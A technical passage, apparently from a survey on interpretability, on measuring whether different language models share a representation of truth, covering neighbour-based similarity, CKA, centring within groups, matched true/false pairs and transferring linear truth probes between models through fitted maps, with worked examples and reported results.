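Small transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, even when each network learned only one of the two languages. Networks trained on too little data did not learn the abstract levels and shared few neighbours, which would explain why agreement rises with model quality. The theory also predicts that removing what a layer carries over from the previous one will make the representations of translated sentences more similar. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B.

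Representations of two languages can share neighbours without sharing coordinates. When a single network learned two artificial languages without any mixed-language sentences, translations had similar neighbours, but a probe trained on one language did not work well on the other, however much data the network had seen. The artificial languages contain no facts, so the theory doesn't settle whether truth belongs to the shared levels.

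### Why neighbours tend to reflect topic

Items on the same topic take up much of each other's neighbour lists when the search set includes them. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, pairs of vision models had an mKNN of 0.48 to 0.68 when the search set held one image per class, and 0.73 to 0.82 when it held twenty. Agreement rose because the extra images of the same class filled every model's neighbour lists.

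A text's nearest neighbour often has the opposite meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole sentences) of two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the cosine similarity to 0.98.

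*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) traces this to how people write. They usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by writing a new sentence. Word overlap with the original, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, averaged about 0.715 for reversals and about 0.062 for full restatements.

Statements about cities are an extreme case. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) splits "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into "The city of Riga is in" and "Latvia", the word that decides whether the statement is true. Replacing "Latvia" with "Japan" makes the statement false, but its word overlap with the original is 6 / 8 = 0.75. The true restatement "Riga is a Latvian city" has an overlap of 3 / 9 = 0.33.

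Averaging hidden states over tokens brings the true and false versions of a sentence even closer together. If each word is one token, only two of the eight tokens, the country and the full stop, have different hidden states.

The last token may behave differently. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements form separate groups in the larger LLaMA-2 models, so a false statement's nearest neighbour there could be another false statement. Researchers need to check whether this happens for each model and layer.

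### Agreeing on every neighbour but not on truth

Suppose two models, E and F, both have 10 as their first coordinate for statements about Riga and −10 for statements about Osaka. Their second coordinates are:

| Statement | Model E | Model F | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia (true) | 1 | 1 | Riga is in Japan |
| Riga is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | Riga is in Latvia |
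| Osaka is in Japan (true) | 1 | −1 | Osaka is in Latvia |
| Osaka is in Latvia (false) | −1 | 1 | Osaka is in Japan |

Model E's second coordinate encodes whether a statement is true, while model F's encodes the country the statement names. Their mKNN score at k = 1 is 1.00, even though a linear truth probe is perfect on E and no better than chance on F. With 500 cities, the score could still be 1.00, with a chance level of 0.001, so neither a larger dataset nor an ordinary shuffle would reveal this difference between the models.

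If only each statement's opposite is left out, its nearest neighbours will probably be statements about nearby cities. Writing many statements about each city works better, because something other than the city then has to determine which of them are closest together. For example, each of 100 cities could have three wordings, each with the right and the wrong country and with and without "not". That gives six true and six false statements per city, and neither the country nor "not" predicts truth on its own.

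Now k should be 5, the number of other statements about the same city with the same truth value. If both models separate the cities widely, the result depends on how they sort the statements within each city:

| How the models sort each city's statements | mKNN, k = 5 | mKNN, k = 11 | Neighbours with the same truth value, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both by truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% in both |
| one by truth, one by country | 0.40 | 1.00 | 100% and 40% |
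| both by country | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% in both |

With k = 11, each neighbour list contains every other statement about the city, so truth has no effect on the score. The usual k = 10 is nearly as bad, because any two models that separate the cities would score at least 0.90. Setting k to 1% of the search set, which is 12 here, would have the same problem.

The last row shows that even with a suitable k, mKNN alone is not enough to show that agreement reflects truth. Researchers also need to count how many of a statement's neighbours share its truth value. If neighbours were picked at random from the same city, 5 / 11 (45%) would share it, so agreement reflects truth only if both models are clearly above 45%. Shuffling only within each city also gives an mKNN baseline of 0.45, compared with 0.004 for a full shuffle.

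A result near 45% doesn't show that a model lacks a truth direction, because the country may simply account for more of the variation.

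## Separating truth from topic and wording

Hidden states usually vary more with topic and wording than with truth. Even in the controlled datasets of Ying and colleagues, true and false statements are mixed together along the directions in which Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states vary most. To compare how two models represent truth, researchers therefore have to remove the other differences between statements or choose a baseline that includes them.

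### Centring within groups

Centring within groups subtracts the group's average, rather than the average of all the texts, from each text's representation. A group might be all affirmative statements about one city. Subtracting its average removes what those statements have in common and leaves the differences between them.

In the Paris example, the two affirmative statements average (3, 0) and the two negated statements average (−3, 0) in both models. Centring within polarity subtracts these averages, leaving second coordinates of 1, −1, 1, −1 in model A and 1, −1, −1, 1 in model B. Multiplying the two models' coordinates row by row and adding the products gives 0, so CKA, CCA and Procrustes similarity are all 0. mKNN with k = 1 is also 0, because "Paris is in France" now coincides with "Paris is not in Japan" in model A and with "Paris is not in France" in model B. Before centring, A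 and B scored between 0.50 and 1.00 on these four metrics. Models A and C, which share a truth direction, now score 1 on all four.

Every group needs both true and false statements, ideally in equal numbers. If a group contains only true statements, its average includes whatever marks them as true, so centring the group by subtracting that average removes that too.

Centring also removes only the properties that define the groups. Two copies of model B would still score 1 after centring within polarity, because they share a coordinate that reflects the country. Subtracting the average for each country as well would reduce both copies to zeros but leave model A unchanged, since each country appears in one true and one false statement. Real statements differ in too many ways to group by all of them. Researchers should therefore check that a probe still separates true statements from false ones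 after centring, and better than the wording alone allows.

The regression that Cui and colleagues use, which subtracts a multiple of the inputs' own similarity table, is less thorough. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) proves that this regression can leave the difference between two networks' Gram matrices unchanged. This happens when the networks are identical except that one receives a transformed version of every input, and the transformation preserves both the dataset as a whole and the similarities between inputs. The regression then subtracts the same table from both matrices, so the difference between them remains.

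### Matched pairs

The smallest useful group is a true and a false statement that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) subtracts the false statement's hidden state from the true one's, which cancels the topic and sentence form they share. The differences form a table D with one row per pair. Centring within each pair gives the same information, because it leaves half the difference for the true statement and the negative of that half for the false one.

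CKA between two such tables is

‖D_BᵀD_A‖²_F / (‖D_AᵀD_A‖_F × ‖D_BᵀD_B‖_F)

with no further centring. The average row of D is the mean-difference direction, so centring D would remove the very thing we want to compare. In model A, both pairs have the difference (0, 2), and centring would turn them into zeros. In model B the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which centring would leave intact. Standard CKA code centres its input automatically. The easiest way around this is to give it the pair-centred hidden states of all the statements, which already average zero.

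With a full stop, both statements in a pair end in the same token. Without it, the last token is "star" or "planet", and the difference between the statements' activations partly reflects which word each ends in. In six models, leaving out the full stop raised the average AUROC at the embedding layer from 0.500 to 0.534, before the models had computed anything. Using the last word avoids massive activations at the full stop, but it makes truth harder to separate from wording.

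Matched pairs don't solve the problem of negation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction computed from affirmative pairs had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Vicidomini also mixed affirmative and negated pairs and used a singular value decomposition to find the leading direction of their differences. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the direction along which truth reverses under negation, but only 0.157 with the general truth direction. So even after the topic cancels, the largest component can resemble model B's second coordinate.

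Averaging the affirmative and negated differences separately solves this problem. If the averages are t_A and t_N, then t_A + t_N is the general truth direction and t_A − t_N is the direction that reverses under negation. The sum is (0, 4) in model A and (0, 0) in model B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the general direction scored 0.954 on negated statements.

### Shuffling within groups

Researchers can also leave topic and polarity in the data and shuffle texts only within groups. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, show why this is necessary using 20 artificial points in five classes. Two representations placed the classes identically, but the points within each class were permuted. RSA was still 0.93, which would easily pass a test that shuffles all the points, even though the representations match only in where they place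 the classes.

The two kinds of shuffle give opposite verdicts on the Paris models. Suppose again that 250 cities each have the same four hidden states:

| Models | CKA | Average after a full shuffle | Average after shuffling within polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: truth differs | 0.988 | 0.001 | 0.988 |
| A and C: truth matches | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

Both pairs have CKA scores well above the full-shuffle baseline. With shuffling only within polarity, the score for A and B is no higher than its baseline, while the score for A and C is twice its baseline. Therefore only the score for A and C, the lower of the two, is evidence of a shared representation of truth.

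With matched pairs, shuffling means swapping the true and false statements in randomly chosen pairs for one model, which reverses the sign of those rows of D. For N pairs with differences of similar length, the average CKA after swapping is about √(D_A × D_B) / N, where D_A and D_B are the participation ratios of the two difference tables. With 500 pairs and participation ratios of 50, the average is about 0.10. Cancelling a dominant topic tends to raise the participation ratio, so a paired comparison can have a higher baseline than the original comparison.

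The same swaps show how much choosing the best layer inflates a probe's score. When Vicidomini randomly swapped labels within 45 pairs and repeated the search over layers, the best AUROC averaged 0.588, above the 0.5 expected by chance. With the real labels, the best AUROC was 0.938.

There is some evidence that language models agree on more than topic. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models on groups of 50 sentences that share one property. Average RSA was 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning, 0.33 for sentences with the same syntax, and 0.48 for unrelated sentences. They also compared one model's distances between original sentences with another model's distances from original to altered sentences. Reversing who did what, as between "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", barely changed the similarity. Adding or removing negation cut it from 0.43 to 0.18.

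The models' shared geometry therefore depends on negation, but not necessarily on truth. Two models that only detected the word "not" would also show a drop. The effect grew through the middle layers, which Wu and Khosla interpret as a sign that it involves more than the words themselves. None of their groups contrasted true statements with false ones.

### How 14 models arrange their truth directions

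Vicidomini applied matched pairs to 14 models from six families, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The statements came from 33 categories of fact, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or a country's official language. For each model, Vicidomini found one truth direction per category from 60 pairs and calculated the cosine between every two directions, which gave a 33-by-33 table. Vicidomini then correlated these tables between models, using only categories in which both models' directions had an AUROC above 0.6.

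The correlation was positive for all 91 pairs of models and significant for all but one. The average was 0.798 after correcting for noise by dividing each correlation by the highest value that two measurements of that reliability could reach. It was somewhat higher for models from the same family (0.861) than for models from different families (0.786). Correlations were close to zero in the models' early layers.

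This is good evidence that the models relate different kinds of fact in similar ways, but it doesn't compare one model's truth directions with another's. Every cosine is between two directions in the same model, and the study fitted no map between models. If two models had identical tables, a single rotation would map all of one model's category directions onto the other's, but that rotation might not fit anything else in the two models, such as their hidden states for neutral texts.

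The correlation also ignores the overall level of the cosines. One model could have cosines of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 between the truth directions of three categories, and another could have 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2. Their tables would correlate perfectly, even though the first model uses nearly the same direction for all three categories and the second uses three almost perpendicular ones.

The shared arrangement may partly reflect the answers instead of truth. Several categories have languages as answers, so "French" and "Italian" can appear in the pairs for both mother tongues and official languages. By the middle layers, the full stop may contain information about the answer. The low agreement in early layers doesn't rule this out, because little of that information would have reached the full stop by then. Leaving out the full stop changed the overall truth direction considerably (the cosine between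 the two versions was 0.474), but the arrangements of the categories in the two versions still correlated at 0.775. Vicidomini treats this as robustness, but it would also be expected if the arrangement came largely from the answer words.

### Whether one direction is enough

A single direction separates true from false statements much better on uniform data than on mixed data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's leading direction had an AUROC of 0.792 on CounterFact, compared with 0.854 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the direction's AUROC fell to 0.638, while the probe's fell only to 0.841. Truth directions also emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, according to Poulis and colleagues.

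Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions at once. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements and searched for up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled the answer. Adding a direction had to turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, removing it had to turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, and responses to unrelated instructions had to stay nearly the same. A truth cone consists of all the combinations of these directions with no negative weights. The table shows how often removing a direction from the cone made a correct answer wrong, in per cent:

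| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models therefore have at least five directions that can switch their answers. It is less clear that all five represent truth, because the search rewarded any direction that controlled "Yes" and "No". Yu and colleagues report that the mean-difference direction aligns with only the first axis of the cone, and weakly (cosines of 0.12 to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B). Its cosines with the other axes were around 10⁻⁹, far smaller than the roughly 0.02 between two random directions at this width. The search procedure almost certainly made those axes perpendicular to the mean-difference direction,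 so the near-zero cosines aren't a discovery about the model. The search also ran separately in each model, so the cones don't show that models share these directions.

Perpendicular directions can contain the same signal. Suppose every true statement has the hidden state (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). Each coordinate separates them perfectly, and the two coordinate axes are perpendicular, but the model has only one truth signal. Ying and colleagues extracted five perpendicular directions from Llama-3.3-70B that were each accurate across all their domains, but these directions may likewise contain the same signal.

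It may also explain a result in *The Confidence Manifold*. Probes for correct answers in 11 models worked best in a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions and got worse with more dimensions. Within that subspace, however, checking whether a hidden state was closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones worked about as well as a trained probe. So within a single dataset, correct and incorrect answers may differ only in their averages.

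The stronger evidence that truth has several dimensions comes from directions that rank statements differently, for example when one direction reverses under negation and another doesn't. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", whose truth the model has no information about. Across 16 models, it found a separate signal for these statements, and the signal for false statements was not simply the reverse of the signal for true ones. A single-axis probe confidently labelled many of the invented statements true or false.

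If truth occupies several dimensions, two models could share the whole subspace while their mean-difference directions correspond to different parts of it. It is better to compare the subspaces, as in Kim and Lee's work on exam benchmarks. One way to do this is to score every statement along a few directions in each model and run CCA on the scores. With five directions per model and 1,000 statements, unrelated noise gives a mean squared canonical correlation of only 0.005.

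### Comparing probes by their scores

The (1, 1) example also shows why the plain cosine between two probe directions can mislead. The two coordinate directions have a cosine of 0 but give every statement the same score. Directions with a high cosine can also give nearly opposite scores. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated dimensions, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 10,000, as a massive activation might have. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores correlate at −0.98 because the second dimension dominates both scores and its weights have opposite signs.

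Mahalanobis cosine takes these variances into account:

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states of the test statements. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores. It equals 1 for the two coordinates in the (1, 1) example.

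Ying and colleagues used Mahalanobis cosine to explain which probes transfer between domains in Llama-3.3-70B. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for plain cosine. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on sycophantic lying reached only 0.60 on definitions, yet plain cosine was near zero in both cases. They attribute this mismatch to the thousands of dimensions along which the hidden states barely vary, which add noise to plain cosine but have almost no effect on a probe's scores. In simulations with five kinds of data, Mahalanobis cosine accounted for at least 95.7% of the variation and plain cosine for at most 55.3%.

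One of the two probes comes from the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so correlating with its scores is almost the same as correlating with the labels. This makes the near-perfect fit less surprising. Mahalanobis cosine thus explains why a probe transfers, but it can't predict transfer to a domain that has no labels.

These results concern probes within one model. The formula doesn't work for probes from different models, but we can still correlate the probes' scores on the same statements.

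### Agreement that the labels guarantee

Probe scores can be similar across two models that have nothing in common beyond having accurate probes, because each probe has learned to match the same labels. Suppose two probes are each 95% accurate, with independent errors. Both are right on 0.95² = 90.25% of statements and both are wrong on 0.05² = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. If half the statements are true, their predictions correlate at 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81. CCA and Procrustes similarity between the two columns of predictions are also 0.81, and CKA is 0.81² = 0.66.

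The problem is worse on the statements used for training. As with CCA, having more dimensions than statements allows a perfect fit to any labels, so two models' training scores could correlate at 1 even if their hidden states were noise. Researchers therefore need to compare scores on held-out statements and keep both members of a matched pair on the same side of the split.

The more informative quantity is the agreement that remains among true statements and among false statements taken separately, where the label is constant. The next table assumes 1,000 statements, half of them true, and two probes that each make 50 errors, 25 on true statements and 25 on false ones:

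| Errors in common | Agreement | Correlation over all statements | Correlation within true and within false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (expected if independent) | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The overall correlation is high in every row, while the one within each label starts at 0.

If both probes are perfect, as for models A and C, they necessarily agree and there are no errors to compare, but their numerical scores can still be useful. One can subtract the average score of the true statements from each true statement's score, do the same for the false ones, and correlate the remainders. A positive correlation means that statements scoring above the average for their label in one model tend to do so in the other. In A and C, every true statement has the same score, so no variation remains to correlate, and their perfect agreement follows from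 the labels alone.

Topic can make the probes agree here too, for instance if both give higher scores to statements about famous cities. The averages should therefore come from statements with the same topic, polarity and label, and the baseline should come from shuffling within those groups.

Labeling mistakes in the dataset are another source of shared errors. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, two probes that track the truth perfectly will appear to make the same 20 errors, and their predictions will correlate perfectly within each label. Reading the statements that both probes appear to get wrong can help identify these mistakes.

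## Transferring a truth probe between models

Two truth probes trained on the same labels can agree even if their models have nothing else in common. A stricter test is to train a probe only on model A, apply it to model B using a map fitted without truth labels, and check whether it still separates true statements from false ones. Researchers usually transfer probes to avoid retraining them for every new model, but transfer is also the most direct test, short of steering, of whether two models' truth directions correspond.

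### The procedure

1. Run both models on several hundred neutral anchor texts and record one hidden state per text, from a layer chosen in advance.
2. Centre the two activation matrices and fit a map between them, such as the Procrustes rotation Q that brings A's hidden states as close as possible to B's.
3. Train a truth probe on labelled statements in model A. Call its direction w.
4. Carry the direction into model B as Qᵀw, and use it to score held-out statements there.
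5. Train a probe of the same kind in model B and compare the two AUROCs.

The result is usually given as retention:

retention = (AUROC of the carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

If B's own probe reaches an AUROC of 0.90 and the carried probe reaches 0.80, retention above the chance level of 0.5 is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. To estimate how much AUROC varies by chance on these statements, researchers can carry a few hundred random directions through the same map and measure how far their AUROCs fall from 0.5. They should not reverse the sign of the carried probe after seeing the result, because an AUROC near 0 means the correspondence has failed.

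The map must not depend on which statements are true, because almost any map can be adjusted to make the transfer succeed. Suppose M is a linear map that turns directions in A into directions in B, and w_A and w_B are the two models' own truth directions. The map

M + (w_B − M w_A) w_Aᵀ / ‖w_A‖²

sends w_A exactly to w_B and treats every direction perpendicular to w_A as M did. A map between widths of 4,096 and 3,584 has almost 15 million entries, so this change would hardly affect how well it fits ordinary text. Insisting on a rotation doesn't solve the problem either, since some rotation takes any given direction to any other.

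### Results for six models

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) applies this procedure to six models from four families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters each: two Qwen models, two Gemma 4 models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Each model can be the source or the target, which makes 30 directed pairs. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia. Hidden states came from the last token of the prompt, at the layer 60% of the way through each model.

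The truth task used 300 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA for training and 300 for testing, with no question in both sets. The other tasks were to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (hh-rlhf), unsafe prompts from safe ones that contain alarming words (XSTest), and hard mathematics problems from easy ones (MATH-500). These are the median results for mean-difference probes on the first 12 pairs:

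| Task | Carried probe | Target's own probe | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% |
| XSTest | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% |
| MATH-500 | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% |

An AUROC of 0.82 is far above chance, but truth had the lowest retention of the four tasks. The 86% retention is relative to the target's mean-difference probe, and it falls to 74% relative to the target's stronger logistic regression probe. Across all 30 pairs, the median AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.806.

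The result depends heavily on depth. Halfway through the models, the transferred truth probe reached only 0.67 on the first 12 pairs, with 59% retention, and 0.76 on the 18 pairs added later, with 76% retention. Alpman and Altun had chosen 60% as their main depth in advance, so they did not simply pick the better result, but the 86% applies to that depth and is not a general property of these models.

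We can also judge the transfer by how many labelled examples it replaces. On TruthfulQA, a transferred probe did about as well as one trained directly on 21 labelled examples from the target model. The benefit is therefore modest for anyone who has the labels, but that doesn't weaken the evidence that the models share something.

Alpman and Altun also averaged the probes transferred from several other model families into the same target. This raised the median on TruthfulQA from 0.808 to 0.821 and helped in all six target models. Combining averaging with 20,000 anchors raised the median to 0.838 and retention to 92%. Averaging would be expected to help if probes from different families share a component and each has its own errors, which partly cancel.

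### The best probe at home transfers badly

The probes that work best in their own model are not the ones that transfer best. Alpman and Altun showed this with a family of probes that runs from one extreme to the other:

w(γ) = Σ(γ)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean-difference direction, and Σ(γ) is a blend of two matrices. At γ = 0 it is the covariance of the hidden states within each class, so the probe gives extra weight to directions in which the statements vary little. At γ = 1 it is the identity matrix up to a constant, and the probe is simply the mean-difference direction. On TruthfulQA, the first 12 pairs gave these results:

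| γ | Target's own probe | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.602 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.739 |
| 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.824 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowers AUROC by 0.06 within a model but slightly improves transfer, a trade-off that Sadeghi and Becker also reported in November 2026. More training data can make transfer worse. With γ fixed at 0.1, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples raised AUROC on the model the probe was trained on from 0.83 to 0.89, but lowered AUROC on the model it was transferred to from 0.72 to 0.62.

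The reason seems to be that models are most similar along their high-variance directions. When Alpman and Altun compared each direction in the source model with its transferred version in the target model, agreement rose with the direction's variance in all 120 combinations of model pair and task. A probe that relies on low-variance directions can therefore use real information about truth that is specific to its own model. This suggests that two models share only some of the information that makes truth decodable in each.

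### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

A rotation is a natural first choice of map. McCann (2026) found that small transformers trained independently differ by essentially a random rotation, and that fitting one rotation on a single batch of activations was enough to transfer features and steering vectors between them. A rotation works less well between models from different families. In *Linear operators between language model families*, a rotation explained 22% of the variance, while an unrestricted linear map explained 46%.

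One might therefore expect more flexible maps to carry probes better. Alpman and Altun tested five of them on all 30 pairs, and every one fitted the anchors better than the rotation and transferred the probes worse:

| Map (600 anchors) | Cosine on held-out anchors | TruthfulQA | Median of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 0.60 | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Rotation after whitening | 0.68 | 0.753 | 0.851 |
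| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.753 | 0.853 |
| Neural network alone | 0.67 | 0.694 | 0.812 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.746 | 0.827 |

With 20,000 anchors, ridge regression explained 66% of the variance in held-out anchors, against 23% for the rotation. Its four-task AUROC was still lower (0.870 against 0.891), so a shortage of anchors does not explain the lower AUROC. Part of the gap in fit comes from scale, because a rotation can't shrink uncertain predictions. Multiplying the rotation by a single well-chosen number raised its explained variance from 23% to 41% and left every AUROC unchanged.

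The rest comes from how variance is distributed. Ridge regression finds the best linear map while penalising large weights. In a simple case where two models have identical coordinates, it multiplies each coordinate by λ / (λ + p), where λ is the coordinate's variance in the anchor texts and p is the penalty. Suppose topic has a variance of 100, truth has a variance of 1, and p is 7. Ridge regression then keeps 93% of topic but only 12.5% of truth, whereas a rotation would keep both at full size. The ridge map still explains 98.8% of the variance in the anchors. A probe that used only the truth coordinate would rank statements the same as before, because all its scores shrink by the same factor. But a real probe also picks up some topic by accident, and that part now counts about 7.5 times as much relative to truth.

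Measurements on real models resemble this example. Alpman and Altun sorted the anchors' directions of variation into quarters. The top quarter contained 97.3% of the anchors' variance, but about 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared length lay outside it, as did 40% of the MATH-500 probe's. Ridge regression kept 88% of the size of the top quarter and 12% of the bottom quarter. With 20,000 anchors, the direction carried by the rotation had an average cosine of 0.43 with the target model's own mean-difference direction, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for ridge regression and the non-linear maps.

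Whitening fails because it gives low-variance directions, where the models agree least, as much weight in fitting the rotation as the directions the models share.

Fit and transfer can improve together, as the rotation's did when the number of anchors grew from 600 to 20,000. But fit measures how well a map reproduces the anchors' largest differences, and truth is not one of them. Researchers who choose a map by its reconstruction error can easily end up with one that loses the truth direction.

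### Which texts to use as anchors

The kind of anchor text had little effect on truth in most of Alpman and Altun's tests, with two exceptions:

| 600 anchors from | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia prose (SQuAD) | 0.806 |
| Program code | 0.815 |
| Text in ten languages | 0.812 |
| Prose, code, dialogue and other languages mixed | 0.810 |
| Dialogue only | 0.778 |
| Unlabelled question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA | 0.857 |

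The variety of the anchors mattered more when the test data differed from the training data. For a probe that detects malicious instructions hidden in prompts, the mixed anchors raised AUROC on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.78 to 0.89.

The last row of the table has the best score, but it is weaker evidence of a shared truth direction. Part of the gain comes from the anchors sharing the test items' template. More importantly, these anchors include both true and false answers. Both models process the same answers, so the map can learn which direction in B varies with truth in A, even without labels. For models A and D, whose truth coordinates have opposite signs, true and false statements would determine the sign that neutral anchors can leave undetermined, and the transfer would be perfect.

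In the same paper, Alpman and Altun also trained a regression to predict the source probe's scores directly from the target's hidden states, instead of fitting a map between the models. On unlabelled TruthfulQA anchors this reached 0.870, slightly better than the rotation. The regression is in effect a new probe trained on the target with the source probe's scores as labels, which only requires that truth be decodable in both models. With the Wikipedia anchors, the regression reached 0.747 and the rotation 0.806. The rotation's score is lower with these neutral anchors, but it is better evidence of whether the two spaces correspond.

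Neutral anchors such as Wikipedia sentences are nearly all true, so they vary little in truth, and a map can align only directions along which its anchors vary. A truth probe that still works after transfer must therefore overlap with something that differs between ordinary sentences, perhaps how familiar or plausible they are. The number of anchors also limits how many directions the map can align, since 600 texts span at most 599 directions after centring. Alpman and Altun estimate that this limit alone reduced the agreement between truth directions on TruthfulQA by about 18%.

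### Probes that point elsewhere but still work

On MATH-500, the transferred probe kept about 95% of its above-chance performance, although its cosine with the target's own probe was only about 0.13. That cosine is higher than two random directions would have, but low enough that most people would conclude the transfer had failed.

The result is less strange given that AUROC depends on both the distance between the classes along a direction and the spread within each class. Suppose the two class averages differ only along the target's own probe direction. Along a carried direction whose cosine with it is 0.13, the distance between them is 13% as large. If the spread within each class is also 13% as large, the classes overlap as much as before and AUROC doesn't change. This is possible because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. The case is limited evidence, though,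 because the task was problem difficulty rather than truth, the target's own probe reached an AUROC of only 0.79, and the test set had 108 problems.

On TruthfulQA, the directions agreed better but far from completely. Alpman and Altun trained probes on separate halves of the data to estimate how much disagreement came from sampling noise. After they corrected for this noise and for the limited span of the anchors, the agreement was 0.37 on the first 12 pairs, where 1 would mean the same direction.

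A probe can also keep its performance despite a change in direction when one model is derived from the other, and it then needs no map. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Thirty-eight control directions built from unrelated labels rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was not specific to safety. A low cosine between a transferred direction and the target model's own direction is therefore poor evidence that the two models encode a property differently.

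### Relative representations, stitching and layer maps

Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations in 2023. This method replaces each hidden state with a list of its similarities to the anchor texts, as in the *Rift* study of deception. A probe trained on one model's lists then works on another's without a fitted map between the models.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined the hidden states from all of a model's layers into one long vector and measured its angle to 300 anchors. Their probes predicted which of two answer options was correct:

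| Dataset | Same model | Another model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.994 | 0.992 | 99.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% |

The near-perfect transfer in the first two rows may have a simpler explanation than a shared representation of truth. Capable models usually choose correctly, so a probe for the correct option could do well by detecting which option the model was about to choose. The hidden state came from just before the model answered, and similar probes predicted the model's own choice with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Transfer was much weaker on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit wrong answers. The anchors also came from each task's own training data, so they were not neutral.

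Alpman and Altun found that this method had a median AUROC of 0.71 over their four tasks with 600 neutral anchors. The rotation reached 0.82 with the same kind of logistic probe and 0.88 with mean-difference probes. Scaling every layer's activations to the same length before joining them raised the first method's median from 0.71 to 0.735, so one cause of its lower score is that layers with large activations dominate the angles.

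In model stitching, researchers fit a map between two models and then let the second continue the computation from the first one's hidden states. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps with an offset in both directions between a small and a larger model of the same family, penalising pairs of maps that did not undo each other. Stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium raised the larger model's prediction error by 11%, and stitching Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B raised it by 39%. On average over eight classification datasets, probes trained on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters worked about as well on a 160-million-parameter one as that model's own probes. This is good evidence that probes can transfer between models trained on the same data, but whether they transfer between families remains unknown.

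Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) question the usual assumption that each layer of one model has a single counterpart in another model. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, they trained a small network to rebuild each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of another model's layers, with weights that depend on the input. They used about a thousand general conversations and 42 directed pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each layer drew on a band of layers at roughly the same relative depth, and restricting the map to one source layer made it clearly worse at matching texts between models.

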